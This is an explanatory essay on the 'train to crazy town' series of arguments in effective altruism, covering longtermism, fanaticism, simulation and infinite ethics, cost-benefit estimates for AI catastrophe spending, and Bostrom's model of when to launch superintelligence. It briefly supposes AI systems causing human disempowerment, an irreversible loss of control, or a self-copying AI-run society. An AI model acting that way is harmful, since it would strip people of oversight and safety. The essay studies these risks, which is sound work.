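# From AI Risk to Fanaticism, Infinite Ethics and Simulations: The Steps of the "Train to Crazy Town"

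## What is the "train to crazy town"?

The "train to crazy town" is a metaphor for a series of arguments in moral philosophy and decision theory. The arguments begin with ideas that many people already hold, for instance that a stranger's life matters as much as a neighbour's, or that it is better to save ten people than one. They lead to claims that hardly anyone would accept on first hearing, for example that the welfare of people who will live millions of years from now outweighs almost everything at stake today, that a tiny chance of a good enough outcome should determine what we do, or that we are probably living inside a computer simulation. Each argument is a possible stop, and people who use the metaphor usually want to know where to get off and why.

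The phrase comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and arithmetic to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Worry about artificial intelligence is one way onto the train. Someone who fears that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe will eventually ask how bad it would be, and some of the best-known answers appeal to the far future or to even stranger ideas.

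### Where the image comes from

The image of the train seems to be Ajeya Cotra's. She used it in January 2021 on a podcast, Wiblin and Harris's *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (2021), to explain a split among her colleagues. She was then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that expected to give away billions of dollars. The near-termists there worked on problems such as global poverty and factory farming, and the longtermists on the far future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "astronomical waste" argument divided them. In Cotra's summary, humanity has a very good chance of settling space and building a society far larger than Earth could sustain and very hard to wipe out. If so, nearly all the good we can do lies in protecting that chance, which means reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent,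 drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In her picture, near-termists get off the train before existential risk becomes their only concern, while longtermists stay on, "and there may be further stops".

As Cotra told it, people could get off the train without refuting any argument. Her near-termist colleagues cared about future generations in an ordinary way. They had funded Target Malaria, a project to eradicate malaria, partly so that people not yet born would never catch it. But they resisted letting one philosophical argument persuade them to drop every other recognisable charitable goal.

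Cotra herself had been more willing to commit fully to astronomical waste before she considered the arguments that lay beyond it. The doomsday argument holds that if human history is going to be immensely long, it is surprising to find ourselves so near its start, so perhaps it will be short. The simulation argument holds that a giant future civilisation might run many simulations of periods like ours, and we could be living in one. She did not commit to either argument, but this line of thought had taken her somewhere "weirder than I am comfortable with", which gave her more sympathy for people who had felt the same way one stop earlier.

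The phrase reached a wider audience in July 2022, when the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed William MacAskill, a philosopher and a leader of the effective altruism movement, on Conversations with Tyler (*William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation*, 2022). MacAskill applied it to moral philosophy as a whole, where theorizing leads us away from our initial intuitions and we have to decide how far to go. He said he gets off the train before the point where a one-in-a-trillion credence in an infinitely good heaven would outweigh every finite good. Cowen wondered why he did not get off much sooner, at "stop 2, not stop 17".

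*Getting on a different train* (McLaughlin, 2022) describes how the blogger Sam Atis uses thought experiments to test how many of utilitarianism's awkward implications he can accept. Utilitarianism is the view that we should bring about as much welfare as possible. Atis accepts that a surgeon should kill one healthy person and use the organs to save several others. He also accepts the "repugnant conclusion", that a vast enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller population of people with wonderful lives. But he balks at pressing a button that has a 51 per cent chance of doubling all the value in the world and a 49 per cent chance of destroying everything, because anyone who finds one press worthwhile should keep pressing, and will sooner or later destroy everything. Atis wanted a principle for deciding when to get off the train, that is, when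 to stop accepting such implications. McLaughlin doubts that one exists, and suggests that the train may not stop before crazy town.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used the image more pointedly, to challenge the idea that longtermism is the end of the line, where consistent reasoning leads and only common sense holds people back. His Oxford thesis, *A stranger priority?* (2022), examines three topics that lie beyond longtermism: simulation arguments, the ethics of infinite worlds, and anthropic reasoning, which means drawing conclusions about the world from the fact that one exists and from one's place in it. It argues that all three could upset the assumptions behind the most straightforward case for longtermism. If that is right, longtermists have a "crazy train" problem of their own. When Carlsmith posted the thesis online, he added that he now saw a good deal more to say in longtermism's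 defence than it had explored.

In *The train to crazy town*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2026) separates two fears that the image raises. One is that speculative causes will crowd out the interests of people alive now, and the other is that someone will use the arguments to justify fanatical behaviour. To address the first, Chappell proposes dividing resources among several credible moral outlooks.

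### The outlook that drives it

In *Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion* (Wiblin, Rodriguez and Harris, 2023), Carlsmith described the thinking behind the series as "broadly Bayesian, scope-sensitive, quantitatively oriented". The description should also include impartiality, because the other traits would not lead to very odd conclusions without it.

Impartiality is the idea that a benefit counts the same whoever receives it. Cotra gave "charity starts at home" as the clearest example of an outlook that Open Philanthropy excludes. Carlsmith's version of the idea is that other people are as real as he is, even though his mind puts far less effort into picturing them. Impartiality alone does not settle whether animals, people not yet born or conscious computer programs count, and much of the disagreement at later stops is about this question.

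Sensitivity to scale means that numbers keep mattering as they grow. Most of us are bad at this. A disaster that kills a hundred thousand people does not feel a hundred times worse than one that kills a thousand. McLaughlin calls resistance to this habit the central insight of the early effective altruists. Cotra uses animal welfare to show where sensitivity to scale can lead. Farms hold so many animals in such bad conditions, and helping them may be so cheap, that someone who thinks an animal matters only 0.001 per cent as much as a human could still end up spending most of her effort on animals.

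The Bayesian part concerns belief. A Bayesian (named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes) assigns each belief a probability between zero and one and revises it as evidence comes in. Bayesians seldom set a probability at exactly zero, so far-fetched possibilities, such as heaven in MacAskill's example, usually keep a very small one. Many people in this tradition also assign probabilities to moral theories, and might give one view of ethics 60 per cent and a rival view 10.

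Expected value is the rule that combines all this into a decision. Take each possible outcome of an act, multiply its value by its probability, and add up the results. MacAskill offered Cowen a small case. Suppose that you can either save one person for certain, or take a gamble with an even chance of saving ten people and an even chance of saving nobody. Counting each life saved as one unit:

- Certain rescue: 1 × 1 = 1
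- Gamble: (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0) = 5

The rule favours the gamble, and MacAskill thinks it should. A person who faced the choice a hundred times and always gambled would save about 500 people, while always playing it safe would save 100. That average is less reassuring to someone who faces the choice only once and has a 50 per cent chance of saving nobody, but many people would still take the gamble.

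Only the product of value and probability counts, however, so a larger prize can always make up for a smaller chance. A one-in-a-million chance of saving ten million people has an expected value of 10, twice that of the gamble above. MacAskill challenges anyone who accepts the small case but not the large ones to name the number of lives at which the reasoning fails, whether a thousand, a million or a billion. Cowen did not name one. Earlier in the conversation, he had suggested that utilitarian reasoning is a tool for middle-sized questions, such as whether rent control works or tariffs are good. He replied to the challenge that paradoxes like the repugnant conclusion, which has nothing to do with probability, turn up whenever such reasoning is stretched far enough, so we should expect it to apply less widely. Versions of this exchange recur at most of the later stops. MacAskill himself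 suspects that something goes wrong with expected value when the probabilities are tiny and the stakes enormous.

### The steps in order

The strange conclusions require premises beyond impartiality and arithmetic, such as claims about how long humanity will last, whether it is good to add happy people to the world, and whether the universe is infinite. Each step in the series consists of one argument and the premise it adds.

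| Conclusion | Premise added |
|---|---|
| Reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe is an urgent task | Advanced AI could kill or disempower people now alive, and work today can make that less likely |
| Improving the far future is a key moral priority (longtermism) | Future people count, there may be very many of them, and we can affect how their lives go |
| The far future matters more than anything else in our most important decisions (strong longtermism) | Civilisation could grow to an astronomical size, and adding happy lives is good |
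| Preventing astronomical suffering comes before preventing extinction | Relieving or preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness |
| Any sure good is worth giving up for a tiny chance of a large enough one (fanaticism) | Expected value holds at every probability, and value has no upper limit |
| Infinite stakes outweigh all finite ones, or break the sums altogether | The universe, or the value of some outcome, may be infinite |
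| We should choose with distant copies of ourselves in mind | A choice can matter through what it reveals about other agents, as well as through what it causes |
| We probably live in a simulation | Simulated minds like ours far outnumber unsimulated ones, and we could be either |

### What the image gets wrong

Carlsmith has used the metaphor as much as anyone, but he does not much like it. He objects that the word "crazy" prejudges the ideas. It suggests that one can only dismiss them or go crazy too, which makes it hard to imagine a mature person giving them some weight and carrying on with life. He agrees that the ideas are strange and thinks their strangeness is important, but he does not want to decide beforehand what we can learn from them.

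The word "train" bothers Carlsmith more, because it implies a single route with stops in a fixed order, one destination, and passengers who can choose only when to get off. He told Wiblin and colleagues that basically none of this is true. People come to these ideas from many directions, and someone who rejects much of longtermism can still run into them. Often the reasoning leads to no clear conclusion, only to a point where the usual tools stop working.

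*The Last Stop on the Crazy Train*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), shows that the train could have many destinations. If there is one chance in 10^10 that atoms are conscious, and a conscious atom would have a 10^10th of a human being's capacity for welfare, then the Earth's roughly 10^50 atoms matter as much, in expectation, as 10^30 people. If every large enough set of neurons in a brain has a mind of its own, a single African elephant, with about 257 billion neurons, outweighs all of humanity. And a person who gives any credence to an eternal hell should perhaps drop everything and evangelise. The inputs are guesses, and one reader objected that a theory's probability can't be chosen independently of its stakes, since the bigger the claimed stakes, the less likely the theory may be. The examples still illustrate the problem, because nobody can put atoms, elephants and souls first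 at the same time. Bentham's Bulldog recommends longtermism as the way out, because our descendants will be better placed to serve whatever turns out to matter. Several readers replied that longtermism is not a way off the train.

The train metaphor also leaves no room for partial belief, since a passenger is either on board or on the platform. Carlsmith thinks these ideas should be given differing amounts of weight. When an argument he cannot fault leads to a bizarre conclusion, he takes this as a clue that he is confused about something and that the subject deserves attention. He would want much more before diverting all his resources to it, including the sense that he really understands the idea. A colleague at Open Philanthropy suggested "the wilderness" as a replacement metaphor. Carlsmith thinks it is probably better, since people in a wilderness can explore in many directions and can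 also get lost or eaten, though he kept saying "crazy train" out of habit.

His criticism also applies to the table. The rows run roughly from the familiar to the outlandish, but the lower ones do not all depend on the upper ones. The simulation argument contains no moral premise, so a person with no views about future generations could accept it. A commenter on the forum post *Is eventually expanding beyond our solar system necessary* pointed out, in response to Cotra, that some people prioritize preventing astronomical suffering because they deny that adding happy lives is good. Some of the later arguments also count against the earlier ones. If the doomsday argument is sound, the future is probably much smaller than strong longtermists suppose.

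The first row, concern about AI, is the most independent, because a person can hold it without boarding the train. McLaughlin notes that Scott Alexander, the blogger whose writing prompted Atis's post, has insisted more than once that this concern does not logically depend on longtermism or utility calculations.

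## How far does concern about AI go without the far future?

Someone who cares only about people alive today can still want governments to spend heavily on AI safety. The case is that advanced AI has a real chance of causing a catastrophe within our lifetimes, and that affordable measures would make one less likely. The probabilities are no smaller than those road-safety regulators work with.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

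The most widely quoted figures come from a 2023 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely it was that future advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). Most of the researchers thought the risk fairly low, but a minority thought it very high, which pulled up the mean.

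These answers don't fit the present question perfectly. Grace and colleagues set no date, and humanity might be disempowered but still alive. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also warn that machine-learning researchers' answers to an earlier survey changed implausibly with small changes of wording. Some other estimates do have dates. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the existential risk from AI at 10 per cent over a century, and Joe Carlsmith has put it above 10 per cent by 2070. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, give estimates of existential risk that are roughly a tenth of those from subject experts.

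Some of the starkest warnings in September 2026 came from people building the technology. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading companies of acting irresponsibly. A senior colleague then put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 per cent, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) gives the time frame as ten years. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites an earlier estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 10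 to 25 per cent chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation. Insiders know the systems best, but many people who work on AI safety chose the job because they were already worried, so their estimates are probably higher than those of the field as a whole.

Kauk also ran the survey question on 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and their answers varied far less than the human researchers' did. He thinks the answers probably reflect published polls and other human writing, in which case their similarity adds little evidence.

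Public opinion is poor evidence about the risk from AI, but it affects whether a democracy could act on that risk. In October 2025 the polling firm YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53 per cent said somewhat or very likely (SmarterArticles). *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) covers a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

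Nobody can settle on a number from this, but Shulman and Thornley point out that it is often enough to know that the risk exceeds some low value.

### What would it be worth paying?

Regulators put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. They use surveys, or the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs, to find out how much money people will give up to be slightly safer. If the average person would pay $1,000 to escape a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, 10,000 such people would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million.

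Now suppose that a programme cuts the risk of everyone's death by 0.1 percentage points. For about 340 million Americans:

- Expected deaths prevented: 340 million × 0.001 = 340,000
- Value: 340,000 × $10 million = $3.4 trillion

Shulman and Thornley do the same calculation more cautiously. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a world population below 9 billion, so they assume that each American has only a five-in-nine chance of dying in it. They use the lowest official value of a life, and assume that the government pays everything now but gets the benefit only after ten years, discounting that benefit at 7 per cent a year. They also repeat the calculation with assumptions they find more reasonable.

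| | Round-number example | Shulman and Thornley, cautious | Shulman and Thornley, preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 340 million | 330 million | 330 million |
| Share who would die | All | 5/9 | 5/9 |
| Cut in the risk (percentage points) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Yearly discount over ten years | None | 7% | 3% |
| Value of the cut | $3.4 trillion | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |

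Shulman and Thornley compare this with a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI risk, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade. The package passes even the cautious version of the test. Roughly 80 per cent of the benefit, about $517 billion, would go to Americans alive in 2025. Shulman and Thornley conclude that governments should fund every measure against catastrophes that passes such a test, which would mean spending far more than they do now.

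AI accounts for little of the cost. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for research on how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, how the systems work inside, and the rules under which companies build them. On the cautious assumptions, $10 billion would pay for itself if it had about a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe that decade.

The economist Charles Jones justifies much larger sums in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He notes that if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. In most versions of his model, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on AI risk is justified even if future generations count for nothing. Jones estimates that the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19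 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. One per cent of American GDP is around $300 billion, so his results would justify spending many times more on AI risk in one year than Shulman and Thornley propose for ten. Shulman and Thornley priced specific projects, while Jones estimated how much it would be worth spending if money could reduce the risk.

The weakest part of the case is the claim that spending would reduce the risk by that much. Shulman and Thornley support their figure of 0.1 percentage points with a thought experiment. They imagine a huge number of worlds that match everything we know about ours, and ask whether the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. They find that plausible, and call it a low bar. It may well be, but that is a judgement, and no one has measured how much a billion dollars of AI safety research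 lowers the risk. Their better evidence is that the problem was neglected. When they wrote, the world was spending less than $100 million a year on reducing catastrophic risk from AI, so it is unlikely that all the cheap and useful projects already had funding.

### Does it matter in practice whether future people count?

*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* is partly about how longtermists should act in politics. If it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, governments should demand extreme sacrifices today for minute reductions in existential risk. Voters would reject that, so Shulman and Thornley urge longtermists to ask governments only for what ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports, plus whatever citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, the total would be $1.65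 billion a year, enough to build large refuges whose occupants could rebuild civilisation after a catastrophe.

They think little safety would be lost, because the best measures pass the ordinary test and each makes the next less useful. Suppose a dangerous engineered germ has a 10 per cent chance of escaping, and an escape has a 10 per cent chance of ending in an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1 per cent. Safer laboratories that halve the chance of escape remove half a percentage point. An early-warning system that halves the chance of an escape ending in catastrophe would also remove half a point by itself, but it removes only a quarter of a point once the laboratories are safer.

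Scott Alexander (2022) had reached a similar view less formally in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*. He complained that effective altruists were introducing AI risk with talk of descendants in the year 30,000, when the plainer message was that AI might kill you and everyone you know. He thought longtermists and thoughtful short-termists would rarely disagree about what to do. He had to invent a case where they would, a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and removing a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear war that kills all 10 billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, so a short-termist has no preference. A longtermist, who also counts everyone who would never be born, strongly prefers to remove the risk of war. Alexander doubted that real choices look like this, since nobody can offer to end a billion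 people's poverty with certainty.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster, found this convergence suspicious and did the sums. Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, borrowed an old estimate that an extra $100 million a year could reduce AI risk by a hundredth of its size, and assumed that the spending would last 30 years. Taking Ord's 10 per cent for the total risk:

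- Cost: 30 × $100 million = $3 billion
- Present lives saved, in expectation: 8 billion × 0.1 × 0.01 = 8 million
- Cost per life: $375

The charity evaluator GiveWell put the cost of saving a life through the best global health programmes at about $4,500. AI safety looks twelve times more cost-effective on Lifland's estimate, but he thought his inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, and concluded that the two were roughly on a par. His estimate for animal welfare, $450 for the equivalent of a human life, was almost the same as for AI.

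Most of the corrections readers suggested made AI safety look worse. One reader expected later donations to achieve 10 to 100 times less than the first billion dollars, which would raise the $375 figure to between $3,750 and $37,500. Another observed that a century's worth of risk reduction mostly protects people not yet born, because those alive now will age and die before then. The grantmaker Luke Muehlhauser thought the projects available for funding would reduce AI risk much less than Lifland's source assumed. Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Open Philanthropy, said that an advantage of 4 to 20 times "doesn't seem like a slam dunk".

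Lifland and the cost-benefit analysts disagree less than they appear to, because they use different standards of cost-effectiveness. An American regulator will pay $7 million or more to save an American life, while a donor who will help anyone anywhere can save a life for a few thousand dollars. Shulman and Thornley's whole package, at $400 billion for a 0.1-point cut in risk, would save about 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, or one for every $80,000. That is a very good price by a government's standard, but a donor who counts only present people could do better elsewhere. The AI measures alone may be much cheaper per life, though that depends on how well they work. Lifland accepted that society should spend more on existential risk, but he doubted that one could honestly tell a young person to devote a career to it without giving some weight to future people.

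Alexander replied that ordinary people do not choose between their family's survival and bigger cages for chickens by comparing costs per life. He also said that whatever longtermism he had was basically a feeling that human extinction would be extra bad, even compared with many billions of deaths. Here he concedes part of Lifland's point, since that feeling is not only about present people.

### Should people alive today want superintelligence sooner?

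William MacAskill gave Alexander a different reason for caution. He called any agreement between longtermists and others fragile, and predicted that some people who did not care about the long term would want AI faster once they learned how powerful it could become. If it went well, they might live for centuries in bliss, and they might think that worth a modest risk of extinction.

Nick Bostrom, whose astronomical waste argument divided Cotra's colleagues, has since worked this reasoning out in detail. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when the world should launch AI far more capable than any human if only the interests of existing people count. He compares us to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because its players would be safe if they put the gun down, whereas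 about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive is on course to die too.

His simplest model compares launching at once with never launching. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means *x* must be below about 97 per cent. The threshold is this high because 1,400 years is so much longer than 40. If success gave people only 20 extra years, it would fall to 33 per cent.

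The choice is rarely now or never, however, and waiting allows time for safety research. Bostrom's next model has a best launch date, *t*, given by

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the risk of catastrophe today, *r* is the rate at which research shrinks it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the result is negative, the best time is now. The idea is to keep waiting as long as another year of research removes more risk than the year's ordinary deaths cost, which is at most about 2.5 per cent. Starting from a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe, the formula gives these delays:

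- Research removes 1 per cent of the remaining risk each year: launch now
- 10 per cent: wait about nine years
- 50 per cent: wait about four years
- 90 per cent: wait less than two years

Very slow progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves so little, and very fast progress because the job is soon done.

Bostrom then changes the assumptions one at a time. Caring less about distant years of life delays the launch, because it reduces the value of the long life a launch could bring but hardly changes the danger of dying soon. If life after the launch would also be much better than life now, the delays get shorter. Aversion to risk lengthens them again. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them on the spot, although the simplest model treats that as an even bet. Giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because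 the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

Two changes would matter more. If medicine defeated ageing without superintelligence, few people would die while waiting for it, and a delay of 50 years could make sense. A delay would also make more sense if a life is essentially complete at about 70 and gains little from further years, but Bostrom thinks people believe this only because old age is now so often miserable.

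He also expects safety research to go fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, when researchers can test that system directly. The best course in many versions of the model is therefore to hurry to that point and then pause for some months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He does not propose this as a policy, because a badly run pause could drive the work into military programmes or to less scrupulous countries, and a temporary ban could become permanent.

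In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic objected that its calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and that people would quote it in support of haste anyway. Bostrom answered that he would not, all things considered, endorse the view that only existing people count, but that it might be one component of a more plausible outlook.

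His models still support safety research, which reduces the danger whatever the launch date, but they undermine the assumption that anyone who fears AI on behalf of the living must want a long delay. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, and who counts only existing people, may have reason to accept that risk after a short pause. To argue for waiting decades, one usually has to doubt the promised life extension, care about something besides years of life, or give weight to people who do not yet exist.

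### Who stops here, and who never gets this far

The journalist Matthew Yglesias stops at this step, holding in *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* that curbing existential risk seems important "even without big philosophy ideas". Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is close to this position. He says in *Debating myself* that he is convinced AI risk is important mostly because it is so large and so neglected, and that he would be convinced even on modest estimates of how many people it affects. He is less sure that anyone should work on such risks if they were very small, and has mixed feelings about the idea that creating a good life is as valuable as preventing an early death. Concern of this kind depends on the facts and would largely disappear if the danger turned out to be a thousand times smaller, whereas a strong longtermist might carry on as before.

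Other people, including the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, reject the probabilities. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he calls predictions that AI will soon kill us irresponsible. He accepts that AI has solved major mathematical problems but denies that this shows it can invent new concepts or keep improving itself without human help. He compares self-improving AI to the attempt to create life in a laboratory, where chemists have made many of the parts but still cannot get them to sustain one another. This is an objection to a runaway intelligence explosion, but the case for spending on safety requires only AI systems that are capable of enormous harm and hard to control. To refute the cost-benefit argument on probability alone, a sceptic would have to be confident that the risk is far below even the superforecasters' estimates.

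Doubts about whether anything helps are more damaging, because even a 50 per cent risk of extinction is no reason to fund safety research that achieves nothing. Muehlhauser takes the danger seriously but thinks the available projects do little to reduce it. Lifland went further, saying it was unclear whether past AI safety work, apart from bringing people into the field, had done more good than harm.

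## What does longtermism add?

Longtermists accept the reasons for protecting people alive today and add the interests of everyone who might live after them. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, describe the view roughly as the idea that improving the long-term future is "a key moral priority of our time". This is a fairly modest claim, because there can be other key priorities. A government could act on it by spending a few per cent of its budget on pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Strong longtermism puts the far future first in our most important decisions, which leaves much less room for other causes.

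The best-known argument for the strong view is in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. They argue that far-future effects do most to determine both how good our options are and what we ought to do. Someone could accept the first claim, about value, and reject the second, about duty, just as you might agree that giving away your savings would make the world better but deny that you have to do it.

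### The claim about value

Greaves and MacAskill's thesis about value has two clauses. In the most important decisions people face today:

1. Every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future.
2. Every option that is close to the best overall does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

The far future begins about a hundred years from now, and "best" means best on the information available at the time of the decision. They apply the thesis to how a society or a donor should spend money that could go to any cause, and to which career a person should choose, but not to every choice. They are unsure whether it would still hold if a tenth of the world's income already went to protecting the future. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) likewise describes the standard case as covering a small set of risks and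 choices, at present levels of spending.

Both clauses rest on a simpler claim, which Greaves and MacAskill call the benefit ratio: the most good we can do for the far future, without doing net harm in the near future, is many times greater than the most good we can do in the near future. Suppose the best far-future option saves 1,000 lives and the best near-term option saves one. An option within 10 per cent of the best overall must then save at least 900 lives. At most one of those can be a near-term life, so at least 899 are in the far future, as the second clause requires. Because 899 is close to 1,000, the option also does nearly as well for the far future as any option could, as the first clause requires.

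The proof of the first clause has a gap. An option that saved 2,000 future lives by sacrificing 1,900 present ones could be the best for the far future but nowhere near the best overall. Greaves and MacAskill therefore prove the first clause only for choices in which no option does net harm in the near future, and they regard this restriction as harmless.

To show that the benefit ratio holds in the real world, they need three premises that the case for protecting living people did without:

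- Welfare counts equally whenever it occurs.
- People who would not otherwise exist count.
- Some of our effects last, and we can foresee them well enough to aim at them.

Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, defend the premise about timing with a choice between saving one person from torture in ten years and saving two people from torture in a hundred years. If nothing else depends on the choice, surely you should save the two. Pain hurts just as much if it comes later, whereas a pound in ten years is worth less than a pound today, partly because we expect to be richer by then and to need it less.

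The premise about people who would not otherwise exist comes from the total view. On this view, an outcome is better the more welfare it contains, so adding happy lives is good. Greaves and MacAskill first assume this view and later try to do without it.

The remaining premise looks doubtful, since most effects of most actions fade or become impossible to trace. Greaves and colleagues answer with the example of a golf ball rolling on a windy green. Nobody can say where it will be in an hour, unless it drops into a hole, where it will stay. They call a condition that lasts in this way a persistent state. Human extinction is the clearest example, because we would almost certainly not evolve again. A society run by an AI might be another, since software can copy itself on to new machines indefinitely. If the world has not yet settled into a persistent state, and we can make it more likely to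 settle into a better one, our influence could last as long as that state does.

### Bednets against AI safety

Greaves and MacAskill use GiveWell's estimate that insecticide-treated bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They treat this as roughly the most good that money can do in the near term, leaving aside animals and more speculative projects.

For AI, they assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and suppose that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least one in a hundred such catastrophes. That spending would lower the risk by at least 1 in 100,000. The number of lives this saves depends on which people we count.

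| | Lives at stake | Expected lives saved by $1 billion | Lives saved per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | – | 250,000 | 0.025 |
| AI safety, counting only people now alive | 8 billion | 80,000 | 0.008 |
| AI safety, counting 10^14 future people | 100 trillion | 1 billion | 100 |

The figure of 10^14 is the lowest of Greaves and MacAskill's projections. It assumes that humanity stays on Earth, has ten billion people per century, and lasts about a million years, as a typical mammal species might. Greaves and MacAskill think the true expected number is vastly higher.

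If only living people count, AI safety does about a third as much good per dollar as bednets, using Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of its effectiveness. Eli Lifland's figures had AI safety doing twelve times as much good as bednets, mainly because he assumed that each dollar would reduce the risk about 33 times as much as Greaves and MacAskill did. If 10^14 future people also count, AI safety does 4,000 times as much good as bednets on Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, and it would still do more good even if they had overestimated its effectiveness a thousandfold.

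Their other examples are weaker on the lowest projection. They estimate that spending $250 billion on health systems to prevent pandemics would save 0.02 lives per $100, slightly fewer than bednets. Finding the last large asteroids has the best data behind it, but would save only 0.00003 lives per $100, fewer than bednets by a factor of about 800. So if humanity's future is no bigger than 10^14 lives, their case for additional spending depends on AI, where they admit there is no hard quantitative evidence about what the money achieves.

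Greaves and MacAskill reply that the AI figures would have to be absurdly low for bednets to be the better choice. If the risk of catastrophe were 0.001 per cent, and $1 billion removed only 0.001 per cent of that risk, AI safety would save 0.001 lives per $100. They consider that combination unreasonable. Their own estimate of the risk is cautious, at a fiftieth of the 5 per cent median in Grace and colleagues' survey, but their estimate of how much the money would reduce it is much harder to check.

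Even a society that can find no good way to help the far future today could pay for research into finding one, or set aside money for later generations to spend when an opportunity appears. To defeat the thesis by arguing that nothing works, a critic would therefore have to be nearly certain that no such opportunity will ever appear.

### From what is best to what we owe

Few people believe that we must always do whatever would have the best effects. Greaves and colleagues imagine a child asking you to wade into a shallow pond to fetch her football. You can say no, even if her pleasure would outweigh the damage to your clothes, but you can't refuse to help if she is drowning. They explain the difference by how much is at stake compared with what you would have to sacrifice.

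Greaves and MacAskill turn this into the principle that we ought to choose an option close to the best when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively small and no serious moral constraint rules it out. They think that choosing where to donate usually meets all these conditions, since a donor who moves $100 from bednets to AI safety gives up no extra money. How much a person or a society should give in total is less clear, but they argue that even if there is a limit to the sacrifices morality requires, people in rich countries are far below it.

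The condition about moral constraints is partly meant to rule out atrocities. Even if the French Revolution made the world more democratic in the long run, Greaves and MacAskill do not think this justified the guillotine. France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror, and they expect there will nearly always be a similar alternative.

Some philosophers deny that very small benefits to each of an enormous number of people can add up to a duty. The billion dollars in the example improves any one future person's prospects only very slightly. Greaves and MacAskill answer that the same reasoning would have excused a Briton from fighting in the Second World War, because one more soldier made hardly any difference to anyone else's chances. They concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves passing up a chance to save many identified people, as the longtermist's choice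 does. This difference matters most in an emergency, such as an earthquake with survivors under the rubble, and less for bednets, because the donor never learns whose life the net saved.

### Does it matter if future people never exist?

On a person-affecting view, one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone. Never being conceived harms no one, so human extinction would be terrible for the people it killed but no loss to the trillions who would otherwise have followed. Leaving the 10^14 future lives out of the worked example brings AI safety back down to roughly 0.008 lives saved per $100.

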